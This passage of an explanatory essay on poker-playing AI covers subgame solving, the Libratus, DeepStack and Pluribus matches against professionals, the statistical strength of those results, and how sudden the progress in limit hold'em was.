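| Unsafe solving | 100% | $0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin with the higher limit | 50% | $0.25 |
| Perfect play | 25% | $0 |

The same idea applies to bad starting hands in hold'em. A sensible opponent folds a seven and a two of different suits before the flop, so a program on the turn doesn't need to defend much against that hand. But the program can't safely raise the limits by the full amount in every subgame it might solve, because the increases could add up to more than the opponent lost through the original mistake.

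### How much it helped

In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm tested these methods on shortened versions of hold'em that were small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. They solved a subgame once, at the start of the last betting round. The table gives exploitability in mbb/g.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
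| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Safe solving made the strategy at least four times less exploitable in every game. Unsafe solving was the best method in one game, but in another it was nearly ten times worse than leaving the strategy unchanged. Tests on the first game alone would not have revealed this failure.

Subgame solving can also replace bet translation. When an opponent makes a bet the program has not prepared for, the program can add that exact bet to the subgame and solve it again, repeating this for each later unexpected bet. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. In another small game, they left one of three bet sizes out of the program's abstraction. With the best translation formula, the program was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g. Nested safe solving reduced this to 119 mbb/g, and nested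 unsafe solving reduced it to 148 mbb/g.

Safe methods had been available for about three years, but no leading program used them because they did worse than unsafe solving in direct matches. Brown and Sandholm argue that these methods were too cautious. They used the most the opponent could win against the blueprint, whereas Libratus used an estimate of what the opponent would win against good play. This gives up the strict guarantee of never doing worse than the blueprint, but Brown and Sandholm proved that if the estimates are off by at most Δ, the result is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that changes only the subgames.

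### Libratus

Libratus, also from Carnegie Mellon, had three parts: a blueprint, a subgame solver, and a program that repaired the blueprint overnight.

The blueprint came from an abstraction that reduced the game from about 10¹⁶¹ decision points to 10¹². The abstraction treated every hand as distinct before and on the flop, then grouped the 55 million possible hands on the turn into 2.5 million buckets and the 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million. Brown and Sandholm solved this smaller game with a version of Monte Carlo CFR that usually skips actions with very negative regret. Skipping them made the algorithm about three times faster.

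Libratus played directly from the blueprint only in the first two betting rounds. From the turn onward, it used the blueprint to estimate what each of the opponent's possible hands was worth, then solved the rest of the hand without grouping cards. It solved again every time the opponent bet. It also changed all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8% from one hand to the next, so that opponents had to keep adjusting.

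Brown and Sandholm (2017) say in an endnote that Libratus used unsafe solving once in each hand, when it first reached the turn, and safe solving after that. Unsafe solving often works well in practice and needs less information from the blueprint.

The remaining gap was in the first two rounds, where Libratus still rounded unexpected bets to the nearest size in its blueprint. Each night during its match against professionals, it looked for first-round bet sizes that its opponents used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It computed responses to about three of them and added those that were finished by morning. Libratus used the players' bets only to choose which sizes to work on, and most of the new responses were meant to work against any opponent rather than exploit these particular players.

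Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the whole project used about 25 million core hours, more than half of them for experiments and testing. The blueprint took about 6 million, somewhat less than the roughly 8 million for the solution to limit hold'em. Subgame solving and overnight repair took about 3 million each. During play, Libratus used 50 nodes of a supercomputer for each game.

Before the match, Libratus played Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner. The table shows Libratus's results in mbb/g, with 95% margins.

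| Version of Libratus | Result |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint, with rarely chosen actions removed in the last two rounds | +18 ± 21 |
| Subgame solving, using only bets that Baby Tartanian8 knew | +59 ± 28 |
| Full subgame solving | +63 ± 28 |

Libratus's blueprint alone was no better than the previous champion, Baby Tartanian8. Most of the improvement came from solving subgames during play, and this improvement appeared even when Baby Tartanian8 had no unfamiliar bets to translate.

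### The January 2017 match

Libratus then played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four heads-up specialists, Jimmy Chou, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Daniel McAulay. Kim and Les had also faced Claudico. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, or 147 mbb/g. It beat each player individually.

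Brown and Sandholm report a *p*-value of 0.0002, treating the hands as independent. That implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/g and a 95% margin of error of about 77. They acknowledge that the hands were not independent, because both sides changed their play during the match. Libratus was patching its blueprint, and the players became more aggressive early in the hand, which Sandholm thought was because they wanted to avoid the later rounds. Even if the true margin of error were 50% larger, the result would still be significant.

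The humans split a $200,000 prize pool whether or not they won. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and they divided the other $120,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the worst performer. A player could therefore still earn more by playing well after the team had fallen hopelessly behind. Sharing a discovery might help a teammate earn more at the player's own expense, but Brown said that the four studied and planned together throughout.

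Libratus won 20 months after Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2015 that no-limit was one to three years from being mastered.

### DeepStack

By then, Bowling's own group had finished DeepStack, a different kind of program developed with researchers in Prague. DeepStack solves part of the game whenever it has to act, rather than using a blueprint. It uses the solution to choose one action and then throws the solution away. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving.

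DeepStack needs to remember only two lists. One gives the probability that it would have reached this point with each pair of cards it could hold. The other gives a value for each pair the opponent could hold, which serves as the opponent's way out when DeepStack re-solves. It updates the lists as follows:

- After its own action, it updates its own probabilities with Bayes' rule and takes the opponent's values from the solution it has just computed.
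- After a new shared card, it removes hands that are no longer possible and takes the opponent's values for that card from the last solution.
- After the opponent's action, it changes neither list.

Under the last rule, DeepStack never has to interpret a bet, because its next calculation starts from the real pot. It can handle a bet of $101 as easily as one of $100.

Solving to the end of the hand every time would take far too long, so before the turn DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current betting round. A poker position at that point has no fixed value, so DeepStack uses a neural network to estimate what every possible hand is worth to each player, based on the pot size, the shared cards and the probability that each player holds each possible hand. CFR changes those probabilities as it runs, so DeepStack runs the network again at every iteration.

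The depth limit reduces the calculation from about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes, which reduces the total to about 10⁷, small enough to solve in under five seconds on one graphics card.

Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's error is below ε and each calculation runs for *T* iterations, exploitability is less than

*k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*

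where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. The proof assumes that DeepStack considers every legal action, so it doesn't strictly cover the program that played.

### Training the networks

The researchers trained the networks backward from the end of the game. They generated 10 million random situations on the turn, each with a pot size, shared cards and probabilities for both players' hands. They solved each one with CFR+, allowing only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, and trained a network to predict the resulting values. This took more than 175 core-years. They then solved a million situations on the flop, using the turn network to estimate values beyond the end of the round, and trained a second network on the results.

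The training situations had to be varied because CFR goes through many poor strategies before it reaches a good one, and the networks must give sensible values for the poor ones too. DeepStack did not learn from human games.

The flop network made larger errors on new situations than on its training data, with an average loss of 0.034 on new situations and 0.008 on the training data. The turn network's figures were closer, at 0.026 and 0.016, probably because it had ten times as many training examples. Part of the error may be harmless, since a poker situation can have several equilibria that give different values to individual hands.

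### The study of 33 players

In November and December 2016, DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries, recruited through the International Federation of Poker. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands online, and the best three of those who finished won prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/g over 44,852 hands. With AIVAT, the correction for luck described earlier, the estimate was 486 ± 40 mbb/g. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so each corrected hand gave as much information as about 44 uncorrected ones.

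Only 11 players completed their 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline. The players who stopped early did much worse, as the table shows. Its second row is calculated from the individual results.

| Group | Players | Hands | DeepStack's corrected win rate (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played 3,000 hands | 11 | 33,000 | 394 |
| Stopped early | 22 | 11,852 | 742 |
| Everyone | 33 | 44,852 | 486 |

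The players who stopped early lost almost as much as they would have by folding every hand. Some may have been weaker, and those well behind had little reason to continue because only the top three would be paid. The headline figure of 492 is therefore weak evidence of how DeepStack would do against a strong, motivated opponent.

Results varied widely even among the 11 players who finished. DeepStack beat ten of them by a significant margin. The median player lost 212 mbb/g, and two lost about 1,000. Martin Sturc did best. He finished ahead in chips, but after the correction for luck he lost an estimated 70 ± 119. Phil Laak, who had helped beat Polaris at limit hold'em in 2007, lost 212 ± 143.

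### Were DeepStack's opponents weaker?

Brown and Sandholm object that DeepStack's opponents were not heads-up specialists, and the DeepStack study largely supports this. Players only had to describe themselves as professionals when they registered, and most professionals play at tables with more players, where the strategy is quite different. Libratus played people whom other specialists ranked near the top of heads-up poker. Murray Campbell, who worked on the chess computer Deep Blue, said in Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans* that it was unclear which program was better, because Libratus had played stronger professionals but DeepStack had won by more.

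DeepStack's larger margin is weak evidence that it was stronger than Libratus. The six best of the players who finished lost to DeepStack by an average of 154 mbb/g, close to the 147 that Libratus won from its specialists. Choosing those six after seeing the results makes them look better than they were, but the comparison still shows how much of DeepStack's margin came from the other players.

Brown and Sandholm also point out that DeepStack was never shown to beat earlier programs head to head. In 2020 Ryan Zarick, Brown and two colleagues reported that their reconstruction of DeepStack lost to Slumbot. But a reconstruction may be weaker than the original. A program that wins little from others can also still be hard to exploit, as Cepheus was.

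DeepStack was therefore probably the first program to beat professionals at heads-up no-limit by a statistically significant margin, and Libratus the first to beat the game's best players. DeepStack also used much less hardware. It ran on a single graphics card and averaged three seconds per action, compared with 15 seconds for its human opponents.

### Looking ahead without a supercomputer

Libratus needed a supercomputer during play partly because it solved every subgame to the end of the hand. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos found another way to stop early. At the depth limit, the calculation lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand, such as the blueprint or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. The program therefore has to find a strategy that holds up against all of them.

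The program Modicum ran on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory. It lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 57 mbb/g when it played its blueprint alone, but won by 6 ± 5 mbb/g when it used depth-limited solving.

ReBeL, which Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2020, is closer to DeepStack. It searches positions made up of probabilities for every hand, like those in the referee game described at the beginning. DeepStack's networks learned from random situations, whereas ReBeL learns from the ones it reaches while playing against itself. Each of its searches provides new training data. Over 7,500 hands, ReBeL beat Dong Kim by 165 mbb/g, with a standard error of 69.

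Student of Games, from Martin Schmid and colleagues at DeepMind, extended this approach to games with and without hidden information. The same algorithm learned chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a hidden player. It was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go but beat Slumbot at poker.

Most of these programs played Slumbot, so their results give a rough comparison.

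| Program | Published | Average win against Slumbot (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Modicum | 2018 | 11 |
| ReBeL | 2020 | 45 |
| Supremus, Zarick and colleagues' improved version of DeepStack | 2020 | 176 |
| Student of Games | 2021 | 7 |
| GTO Wizard AI | 2026 (match played in 2022) | 194 |

Slumbot changed over these years, and big wins over it can be misleading, so the order is not a reliable ranking. But all five programs beat it while computing their strategies during play.

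### Seconds of search against years of training

In a 2024 TED talk, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. The comparison has since become a popular argument for giving language models more time to reason.

The 100,000-fold figure has to be an extrapolation from smaller programs, since nobody built two full-scale versions of Libratus to compare. The blueprint took about 6 million core hours, and 100,000 times as much would be 600 billion, or nearly 70 million years on a single core. Libratus also had no neural network, so the "model" was a table of strategies for an abstraction of the game.

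In the published experiments, which were narrower, safe subgame solving cut exploitability by a factor of four to five in shortened versions of hold'em. Making a blueprint 100,000 times larger would achieve a fourfold reduction if each tenfold increase in size cut exploitability by about a quarter. That rate is plausible for an already detailed abstraction, but the size needed depends heavily on it. If each tenfold increase halved exploitability, a blueprint 100 times larger would be enough.

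Libratus's subgame solving also took a lot of computation, about 3 million core hours, or half as much as computing its blueprint. If all of that went into the match against the professionals, it averaged about 25 core hours per hand.

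## Six players: Pluribus

Libratus beat the best heads-up players in 2017, but people more often play no-limit hold'em at tables of six. In July 2019 Noam Brown, by then also at Facebook, and Tuomas Sandholm announced that their program Pluribus had beaten professionals at the six-player game. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus had no theoretical guarantee like the one behind the heads-up programs.

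### What equilibrium loses with more players

If players in a two-player zero-sum game each choose an equilibrium strategy independently, their combined strategies also form an equilibrium, but with three or more players they may not. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to do that, so players who each choose an equilibrium independently may not end up evenly spaced.

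Suppose the ring is a clock face and there are three players. One equilibrium puts them at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, another at 1, 5 and 9, and another at 2, 6 and 10. If each player follows a different equilibrium, they could end up at 12, 5 and 10. The player at 10 is then only two hours from the player at 12 and would do better at half past eight, so the three positions together are not an equilibrium, even though each player followed one.

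In six-player poker, unlike heads-up poker, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can lose money in the long run. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them a chip. Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing heads. In both, each player breaks even on average. But if one player chooses at random while the other two always choose heads, that player is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one chip per round.

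Equilibria are also hard to find. Efficient methods are known for two-player zero-sum games, but not for two-player games in general. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard as the general two-player case, because any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who makes no decisions and absorbs the other two's combined gains or losses.

With six players, CFR still reduces each player's regret and eliminates actions that are always worse than some alternative. But its average strategy may not approach an equilibrium, and low regret against copies of itself doesn't guarantee good results against other opponents. Brown and Sandholm therefore set a practical goal of consistently beating top professionals.

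### A cheap blueprint

Pluribus learned its blueprint by playing against copies of itself with Monte Carlo CFR, starting from random play and using no hands played by humans. The blueprint is much coarser than Libratus's. It keeps every starting hand distinct but groups hands into only 200 buckets in each later round, whereas Libratus had 1.25 million on the river. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that each flop bucket covers an average of 6,434 hands. The blueprint allows up to 14 raise sizes in some situations, but no more than three on the turn and river.

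Computing Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, with less than 512 GB of memory and no graphics processors. Libratus's blueprint had taken nearly 500 times as many core-hours. Brown and Sandholm put the cost of Pluribus's blueprint at about $144 at the cloud computing rates of the time. That figure covers a single run and excludes development, testing and computation during play.

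Several changes reduced the computation and memory needed to produce the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm estimate that giving later iterations more weight made the algorithm about three times faster. Improving how it skipped actions with very negative regret doubled the speed again. Skipping helps more with six players than with two, because good players fold most hands early and much of the game tree hardly matters. Pluribus also set aside memory for a betting sequence only when it first came up in training, which cut memory use by more than half.

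The biggest reduction in computation and memory came from searching to a limited depth during play, which Brown and Sandholm think cut both by a factor of at least 100,000. Brown explained in an online discussion, quoted in gwern's Reddit thread *Pluribus*, that search was "picking up so much of the slack" that the blueprint didn't need to be very good. These are estimates, because measuring how much each change added to Pluribus's strength would have taken too many hands.

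### Search with four ways to continue

Pluribus mostly follows its blueprint before the flop and searches for a better strategy in every later round. Each search starts from the beginning of the current betting round, treats every hand in that round as distinct, and considers between one and six raise sizes. If an opponent raises by an amount the search didn't include, Pluribus adds that amount and searches again, as Libratus does.

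Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, but the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of players. When three or more players see the flop, Pluribus stops its search at the start of the turn or just after the second raise, whichever comes first. Once the hand reaches the turn, or if only two players saw the flop, it searches to the end of the hand.

Where its search stops, Pluribus lets every remaining player, including itself, choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand. Modicum used a similar method but let only the opponent choose, which made it too defensive.

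There are four options. One is the blueprint, and the others multiply its probability of folding, calling or raising by five and then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the options are:

| Strategy for the rest of the hand | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Biased toward folding | 56% | 33% | 11% |
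| Biased toward calling | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Biased toward raising | 11% | 33% | 56% |

The players choose without seeing each other's choices, and can mix the four options in any proportions. If Pluribus planned to bluff too often, its opponents could switch to the strategy that calls more often, and if it planned to bluff too little, they could fold more.

This search is unsafe in the sense described earlier, because it assumes that the opponents have played as Pluribus would have in their place. Starting from the beginning of the round reduces the risk, because the search can then allow for opponents having played differently in that round. Unsafe search is about four times faster than safe search, because Pluribus can ignore the hands that it expects players to have folded already.

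### Balancing across every possible hand

Pluribus computes a strategy for every pair of cards it could hold, then acts on the pair it actually has. If it computed a strategy for only its actual cards, it might bet whenever it had the best possible hand and never otherwise, and opponents would soon learn to fold to its bets.

Suppose one opponent remains on the river, with a hand that can beat only a bluff. Pluribus could have any of 100 equally likely hands, 30 strong and 70 worthless, and can make a pot-sized bet. The opponent would risk one pot to win two, so calling breaks even when a third of the bets are bluffs. Pluribus should therefore bet all 30 strong hands and bluff with each worthless hand 15/70, or about 21%, of the time. That figure depends on how many strong hands Pluribus could have had, so it can't calculate the figure from a worthless hand alone.

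Pluribus tracks how likely each player, including itself, is to hold each pair of cards, and updates the odds after each betting round. Its searches take between 1 and 33 seconds on two ordinary processors.

### The 2019 matches

In the first experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 that included all four who had lost to Libratus. The professionals played online under aliases and knew which player was Pluribus. They shared $50,000, and each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on their results, adjusted for luck. Within those limits, winning an extra big blind was worth $5.

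After AIVAT's correction for luck, Pluribus's win rate was 48 mbb/g, with a standard error of 25.

In the second experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information about who their opponents were, so they couldn't team up against the human. To reduce luck further, the researchers replayed each hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and compared the results. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands for $2,000, with another $2,000 for whoever did better. Together they lost an average of 33 mbb/g, with a standard error of 15.

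After finishing the paper, the researchers tested Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best six-player no-limit player in the world, according to Facebook AI (2019). The table gives the results in mbb/g.

| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Elias, against five copies | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Ferguson, against five copies | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
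| Loeliger, against five copies | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

Loeliger's result was too close to tell whether he or Pluribus was better. All three players lost an average of 23 mbb/g overall, with a standard error of about 10.

Scientific American's *Humans Fold* points out that Pluribus won at a lower rate than Libratus or DeepStack. The comparison is unfair because players at a six-player table fold most of their hands and have fewer chances to win chips. A good professional wins 30 to 70 mbb/g, according to *1小时赢1000美元的AI赌神是怎样炼成的* (新智元, 2019), a Chinese report on a Q&A with Brown and Sandholm. Pluribus's win rate was in the middle of that range, against much stronger opponents than professionals usually face.

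Pluribus "donk bet" far more often than professionals do, meaning that it called in one round and then opened the betting in the next. It also used a wider range of bet sizes, including very large ones. But its play supported their view that calling the big blind as a first action is a mistake for everyone except the small blind.

### Was the sample large enough?

The 95% interval for the first experiment runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/g. Brown and Sandholm report a *p*-value of 0.028 from a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was profitable. A two-sided test would give 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

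Brown and Sandholm left out 13 hands that the professionals played beyond the planned number. Including them would have noticeably raised Pluribus's win rate, from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/g, so Pluribus must have gained about 33 big blinds in them, after the correction for luck. Facebook AI gives a *p*-value of 0.021, which is what the higher win rate would produce.

If the paper's two experiments are treated as independent and weighted equally, their combined one-sided *p*-value is about 0.002, which is stronger evidence than either gives alone. Pluribus therefore very probably had an edge over these professionals, though the edge could be much smaller or larger than 48 mbb/g.

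### How much depends on AIVAT?

AIVAT reduced the variance in the first experiment by a factor of about nine. Without it, the standard error would have been around 75 mbb/g, and the experiment would have shown almost nothing. Brown estimated that the professionals would then have had to play eight hours a day, five days a week, for four months to get a useful sample.

Brown and Sandholm couldn't fully apply AIVAT to the professionals' individual results because they didn't know the players' strategies, so they used a simpler method that corrects only for the value of everyone's starting cards. Together, those results put the professionals about 73 mbb/g ahead of Pluribus. The standard error is roughly 80, judging by the player with the most hands, so this doesn't contradict the AIVAT result. But Pluribus's win in the first experiment appears only after the fuller AIVAT correction.

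AIVAT's estimate is better because it is unbiased and much less noisy. The main risk, as Kim and Sandholm later pointed out, is that researchers could choose the value estimates after seeing the results. There is no particular sign that this happened in 2019. But outsiders would need both Pluribus's strategy and the hand records to repeat the calculation, and Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play this form of poker for money.

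### Fixed stacks and modest stakes

Every player started each hand with a fresh stack of 100 big blinds. Brown and Sandholm explain that this let them treat each hand as a separate sample, and that 100 big blinds is the standard amount to bring to a table. In an ordinary game, though, stacks become uneven as players win and lose, and good strategy changes with them. The matches don't show how Pluribus would do with much deeper or shallower stacks.

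*Rational AI* (2021), which reuses the published hands to study how people react to wins and losses, also notes that the players did not receive their winnings directly. At $5 per big blind, the stakes were modest for people who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Some may have tried less hard than in their usual games, although they also had reputations to protect.

### Did the professionals have time to adapt?

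Pluribus never adjusts to its opponents, so an opponent who found a weakness could keep exploiting it. Facebook AI acknowledges that programs in other games have started well and then lost once people discovered their flaws. In an interview with Imbue (2023), an AI company, Brown said of poker that "humans are really good at sniffing out weaknesses."

Seven of the 13 professionals played fewer than 3,000 hands, and most of those hands barely involved Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm reply that its win rate stayed fairly steady over the 12 days. That is weak evidence, because the difference in win rate between the first and second halves of the match would have a standard error of about 50 mbb/g. Even a drop in Pluribus's edge from 100 mbb/g to zero would have been only two standard errors.

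The players' opinions are more informative. Las Vegas Sun (2019) reports that Elias found holes in an earlier version that bluffed too often. The researchers then modified and retrained it, and Elias said of the later version that "you couldn't find any holes." This suggests a professional playing against five copies could spot a serious flaw fairly quickly. Brown reported that the professionals he talked to had found no weaknesses and didn't expect to find any with more time.

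At least one participant may have doubted Pluribus's strength. A commenter in gwern's thread recalled a professional telling a data science meeting in Vancouver that Pluribus wasn't that strong and definitely had holes. The account is second-hand, and gwern replied that nobody had exploited those holes. Pluribus isn't available to the public, so professionals can't spend months looking for them, as players can with a commercial program.

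### Multiplayer poker since 2019

The 2019 matches still appear to be the best test of a program against professionals at six-player hold'em. Provost and colleagues explain that such matches are rare because top professionals can earn a lot at high-stakes tables, and researchers have to offer enough to make up for the lost income. Brown added that each extra seat requires another professional and another schedule to coordinate, while the program takes part in fewer of the hands.

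Recent research on multiplayer poker has mostly used easier tests. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) compares several versions of CFR and other learning methods at tables of three to six players, and finds that Monte Carlo CFR agrees best with a reference strategy. But the reference is a rule of thumb that raises a hand's chance of beating one opponent to the power of the number of opponents, so a hand that wins 60% of the time against one player would win 8% of the time against five. Agreeing with this rule doesn't show that a program would win money.

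Other researchers have turned to language models. *PokerGPT* (2024) presents a language model for multiplayer hold'em as a lighter alternative to Pluribus, whose search takes time and memory during play. *SpinGPT* (2025) reports that even leading models play badly when simply asked to play, and suggests that their training data contains fewer good records of poker than of chess.

Small samples remain a problem. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) includes six-player experiments with language models, as well as a heads-up test in which each model played just 100 hands against Slumbot. There, a small Qwen model won an average of 1.5 big blinds a hand and GPT-5 lost an average of 0.7. Even if the standard deviation were only 10 big blinds a hand, each average would have a margin of error of about 2, so Qwen could easily have scored higher than GPT-5 by luck.

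It is also unclear how far Pluribus's success extends to games with many active players. *Beyond Reasoning* points out that most players fold in the first betting round, so a large share of six-player hands soon come down to two players. Pluribus still has to handle six players before the flop and sometimes three or more after it, but much of the betting takes place in situations where heads-up methods work well. In Liar's Poker, by contrast, all players stay involved throughout.

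This may also help explain why self-play worked so well without a guarantee. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) studied multiplayer games that nearly break down into separate two-player zero-sum games between each pair of players. They proved that, under an additional stability condition, strategies learned through self-play in such games can lose only a limited amount against new opponents. Six-player hold'em doesn't break down exactly, since three players can compete for the same pot, and nobody has shown that it comes close enough for the proof to apply to Pluribus. Facebook AI also acknowledges that self-play can fail even in very simple games where players need to coordinate, but poker's rules forbid players from working together.

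## How smooth the gains were

Solving heads-up limit hold'em was a sudden leap by some measures and an ordinary step by others. The best data for comparing the measures come from the University of Alberta, where Bowling and colleagues calculated the exploitability of their group's programs and played each one against Cepheus, their nearly perfect program. The table gives both results in mbb/g.

| Program | Year | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
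|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris | 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean | 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR strategy | 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

The losses to Cepheus are so small that each match needed two million hands, a million deals played from both seats. An ordinary 100,000-hand match has a margin of error of 31 mbb/g, which is too wide to reliably separate Cepheus from even the 2007 Hyperborean.

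Bowling and colleagues also tested PsOpti4, a program from 2003 that plays too slowly for anyone to calculate its exploitability. It lost 74.9 ± 23.7 mbb/g to Cepheus over 40,000 hands. Measured by their losses to Cepheus, Alberta's programs improved by about 47 mbb/g between 2003 and 2007 and by only 19 in the next four years.

### Strategy grafting and the 2009 outlier

The 2009 Hyperborean was the most exploitable program in the table, yet it lost less to Cepheus than any earlier one. Its developers had used a new method called strategy grafting. *Strategy Grafting in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Bard and Bowling, 2009) introduced it as a way to build a strategy too detailed to compute in one piece.

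Grafting starts with a base strategy from an ordinary abstraction and divides one player's decisions into several parts. For each part, the researchers solve a new game that uses a much finer abstraction for that part. The player can choose freely within the part but must follow the base strategy everywhere else, while the opponent can choose any strategy for the whole game. The researchers then join the player's new strategies for all the parts and repeat the process for the other seat.

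The weakness is that each part is solved as if the player still used the base strategy elsewhere. For example, a part covering strong hands may bet more of them because the base strategy bluffs often enough to support those bets, while a part covering weak hands cuts back on those bluffs. Each change makes sense alone, but together they produce a player who seldom bluffs.

Waugh and colleagues proved that grafting cannot make the player do noticeably worse against an opponent who plays the best response to the base strategy. The proof assumes that the researchers know the opponent's abstraction or can solve the game without abstracting the opponent. It also doesn't cover an opponent who plays a best response to the grafted strategy, the case that exploitability measures.

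Their tests on Leduc poker had already shown the danger. They took three abstractions and made a separate graft for each private card. They then played all the strategies against each other, along with three that used grafts only after the shared card was dealt. The table gives average winnings and exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| Base abstraction | Winnings, base | Winnings, grafted | Exploitability, base | Exploitability, grafted |
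|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ranks distinct | −1.6 | +25.0 | 315 | 298 |
| Jack and queen merged | −6.6 | +17.9 | 247 | 466 |
| Queen and king merged | −69.1 | +5.5 | 371 | 507 |

Grafting improved winnings every time but made two of the three strategies much more exploitable. The last one could lose more to a best response than the 500 a player loses by always folding.

In limit hold'em, the grafted strategy beat its own base strategy by 14.5 mbb/g and Alberta's 2008 entry by 18.1. It also narrowly beat the largest single abstraction the group had solved. At the 2009 competition, it came second in the runoff and fourth on total bankroll in a field of thirteen. These results gave the developers good reason to think they had made progress, since nobody could calculate exploitability in hold'em until 2011. Johanson and colleagues reported a consistent decline in exploitability that year,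 but their chart of Alberta's programs had no entry for 2009.

### How big was the jump?

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has looked for sudden jumps in the history of many technologies. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump in years:

jump = (progress since the last data point ÷ earlier progress per year) − years that actually passed

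A long standstill followed by catching up doesn't count as a jump, because the years that passed are subtracted. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

To apply this to exploitability on a log scale, take the Hyperborean programs of 2007 and 2011 as the earlier trend. Exploitability fell from 298.1 to 106.0 mbb/g, a factor of 2.81, which is 1.49 halvings in four years, or one every 2.68 years. Cepheus then reduced it from 106.0 to 0.986, a factor of 107.5, or 6.75 halvings. At the earlier rate, this would have taken

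6.75 × 2.68 = 18.1 years

It took three, so the jump was about 15 years. The table compares this with other ways of doing the calculation.

| Measure | Earlier trend | Final step | Years of progress at the earlier rate | Years taken | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability, log scale | Halved every 2.7 years, 2007–2011 | 106 to 0.986 | 18.1 | 3 | 15.1 |
| The same, including CFR-BR | Halved every 1.7 years, 2007–2012 | 37.1 to 0.986 | 8.7 | 2 | 6.7 |
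| Exploitability, linear scale | Fell by 48 a year, 2007–2011 | 106 to 0.986 | 2.2 | 3 | −0.8 |
| Loss to Cepheus, linear scale | Fell by 4.9 a year, 2007–2011 | 8.0 to 0 | 1.6 | 3 | −1.4 |
| Size of largest game solved, log scale | Grew 3.7-fold a year, 2005–2012 | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ to 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Only the first row passes the ten-year threshold, and it leaves out the CFR-BR strategy of 2012. Including CFR-BR makes the earlier trend steeper and the final step smaller. AI Impacts uses the best result known at each date, so it would include CFR-BR. It would also include the group's other 2012 strategy, which reached 26.6 mbb/g with a finer abstraction. Using that strategy instead reduces the jump to about five years.

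The 15-year figure also relies on an 18-year forecast from four years of data. AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend. A few programs from one group, one of them much worse than its predecessors, are a weak basis for such a trend.

The two linear measures, however, could never have shown a ten-year jump. Exploitability cannot fall below zero, and at 48 mbb/g a year it would have reached zero early in 2013, so even a sudden drop to zero in 2011 would have counted as only 2.2 years of progress. Loss to Cepheus has the same limit. A log scale doesn't help, because Cepheus's loss to itself is zero by definition and zero has no logarithm.

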